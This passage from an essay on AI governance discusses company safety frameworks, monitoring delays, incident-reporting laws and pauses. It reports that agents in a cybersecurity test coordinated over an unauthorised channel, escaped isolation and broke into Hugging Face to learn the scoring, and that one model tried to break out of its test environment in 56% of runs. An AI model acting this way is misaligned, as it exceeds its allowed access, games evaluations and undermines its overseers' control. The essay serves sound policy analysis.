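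At all three companies, a trigger starts a discussion, and people then decide what to do. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Google can respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. Some discretion is useful because tests give false alarms. But managers at Glen Canyon had similar discretion, and in later years they skipped more floods than they released.

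#### Delays of minutes and delays of months

AI companies can stop a computer much faster than a lake manager can stop phosphorus from leaking out of soil. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

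The whole response should therefore take about an hour. This is fast enough for a break-in that unfolds over days, but not for one that takes 20 minutes, unless the automatic controls stop it first. The hour starts only when the monitoring system detects something. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, so a company in a close race has a reason to monitor less.

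Governments hear about problems much later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the deadlines in two state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

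Both deadlines are short by the standards of environmental regulation. If several companies had the same weakness, a report within 72 hours could help the others fix it before it caused a second incident. But after a report arrives, officials still have to understand it, find a legal power that applies and decide whether to use it. The deadlines also concern incidents, so they do not speed up the discovery of a dangerous ability that has not yet caused one.

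Anthropic's own reporting is slower still. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, with information that may be up to 30 days old, and any outside reviewers have another 30 days to comment. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, which shortens the delay when the company recognises the change. METR's review appeared in late October but concerned the risk in July. Earlier in 2026, the length of task that the best model could complete had more than doubled in less time than that delay.

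### Slowing the driver

Even a company that decides to slow down may have little effect on when a dangerous ability appears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted it to do so. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

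That is about 5% to 7% of a six-week delay, probably in part because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and its rivals keep working. For example, if one company would reach a dangerous ability in 12 months and a rival two weeks later, a six-week pause by the first company would delay the ability's appearance by only two weeks.

The pause could still be useful despite the estimate. Anthropic can use the six weeks to protect the model before training it, and a stolen or misaligned model could do harm even if a rival had a similar one. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. This gives it time to find problems before the model starts to influence its successors. Both measures allow more safeguards within the same lead time but do little to lengthen it.

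Several companies would have to slow down together to lengthen the lead time. In two situations, Anthropic's framework commits it to delaying a model that crosses its AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until the risk is contained or it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

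Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival, where the danger may be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to. Google may likewise judge that releasing its own model adds little risk if other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards. Each company could be right that its own decision adds little risk, while their decisions together remove most of the protection, as happened with the ten towns that shared a lake.

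### Whether incidents teach in time

Adaptive management also involves learning from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

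This error was useful by Holling's requirements because it was visible, the damage was limited and OpenAI was willing to change its practices. The company immediately paused models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved in the incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also not used the safeguards from its public products in the test. It later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

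OpenAI used the incident to build a new test, in which a model facing a very hard task could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, and is the kind of improvement adaptive management should produce. But the test cannot fully distinguish a model that behaves better from one that has learned to recognise such tests.

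An organisation also needs people to carry its lessons forward. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its dedicated team for this work, the preparedness team, in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Legal action came more slowly than the company's response. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state sued on 16 November, about four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may encourage other companies to take more care, but a judgment could come several generations of models later.

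Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that governments can shorten this delay by preparing before a crisis. It says crises rarely produce new forms of governance and more often lead governments to use existing plans. For example, American officials had drafted an amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, years before countries agreed to one in Kigali in 2016. With a text ready, they could act relatively quickly once the politics changed.

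For AI, Chatham House recommends draft agreements, "red lines" that countries settle in advance, and emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. With these powers, governments could demand data or temporarily restrict a system, subject to court review. Chatham House also recommends that companies build in ways to shut systems down. Most of these measures shorten the time needed to decide, and they do not require knowing where a threshold lies.

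Triggers still depend on someone noticing that their conditions have been met. Chatham House observes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, and have strong incentives not to share it. It also thinks globally binding rules on autonomous systems are decades away. A government with emergency powers but no information of its own would have to wait for a company's report or for visible damage.

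Unlike a break-in, which has a date, a victim and a culprit, some changes would never produce an incident that could trigger an emergency power. If institutions gradually stopped depending on people, or AI research slowly sped up, there might be no single event serious enough. In the worst case, the first obvious incident would come after the point of no return, which is another form of the legacy problem.

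### Learning by regulation or limits in advance

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that governments should regulate with humility and expect to revise their rules. They write that early railway officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. A government that sets permanent rules for AI now might also guard against the wrong danger.

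Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser do not recommend waiting, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. They think the choice people present between bad rules and no rules is false, because a government can pass a rule and then improve it. They want regulators to collect evidence throughout the life of a rule and to improve their own methods of learning. They admit this is difficult, since agreement is hard to reach and institutions tend to keep the rules they have.

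This is a good argument against treating the first rule as final. It is less helpful where the harm is irreversible, because amending a law after a catastrophe does not undo the damage. Rules that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken. The article begins with the European Union's decision to reopen its AI Act, which it attributes at least partly to American pressure and not only to new evidence.

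The same doubt applies to the companies' frameworks. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to rush and made the tests worse. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company loosened a rule because it learned the rule was too strict or because the rule was inconvenient. A company could make this easier to judge by writing down, before each round of tests, which results would lead it to tighten or relax the rule.

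Others want limits in place before there is evidence of danger. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute organised, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 revision, makes the more modest demand that companies track and evaluate risks "long before they become problems".

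Under an if-then commitment, development continues unless a test reveals danger, so an ambiguous result or a failure to detect danger favours going ahead. A ban reverses the burden of proof so that the same outcomes favour stopping, which is an important advantage if tests are unreliable. But nobody can measure superintelligence in advance, so regulators would have to limit something else, such as computing power, and better methods could make a given amount of computing more dangerous each year. People would also lose any benefits the forbidden systems would have brought, and if a ban covered only some countries, others might take the lead.

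In the earlier calculation, a 20% chance of danger justified immediate safeguards unless the trigger worked about 79% of the time, while a 2% chance did not justify them however reliable the trigger was. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a trigger can work within days for an ability that tests reveal fairly clearly, such as breaking into computers. It gives much less reason to expect a trigger to work 79% of the time for misaligned models that recognise tests, or for AI research that speeds itself up. The case for setting a limit in advance is stronger for those two dangers, although there is weaker evidence that they exist.

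Supporters of a ban also have to explain how anyone would gather the evidence to lift it. Researchers could study dangerous models in sealed environments, much as lake managers could run trials in one bay. Those environments may not contain the models, though, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be in one.
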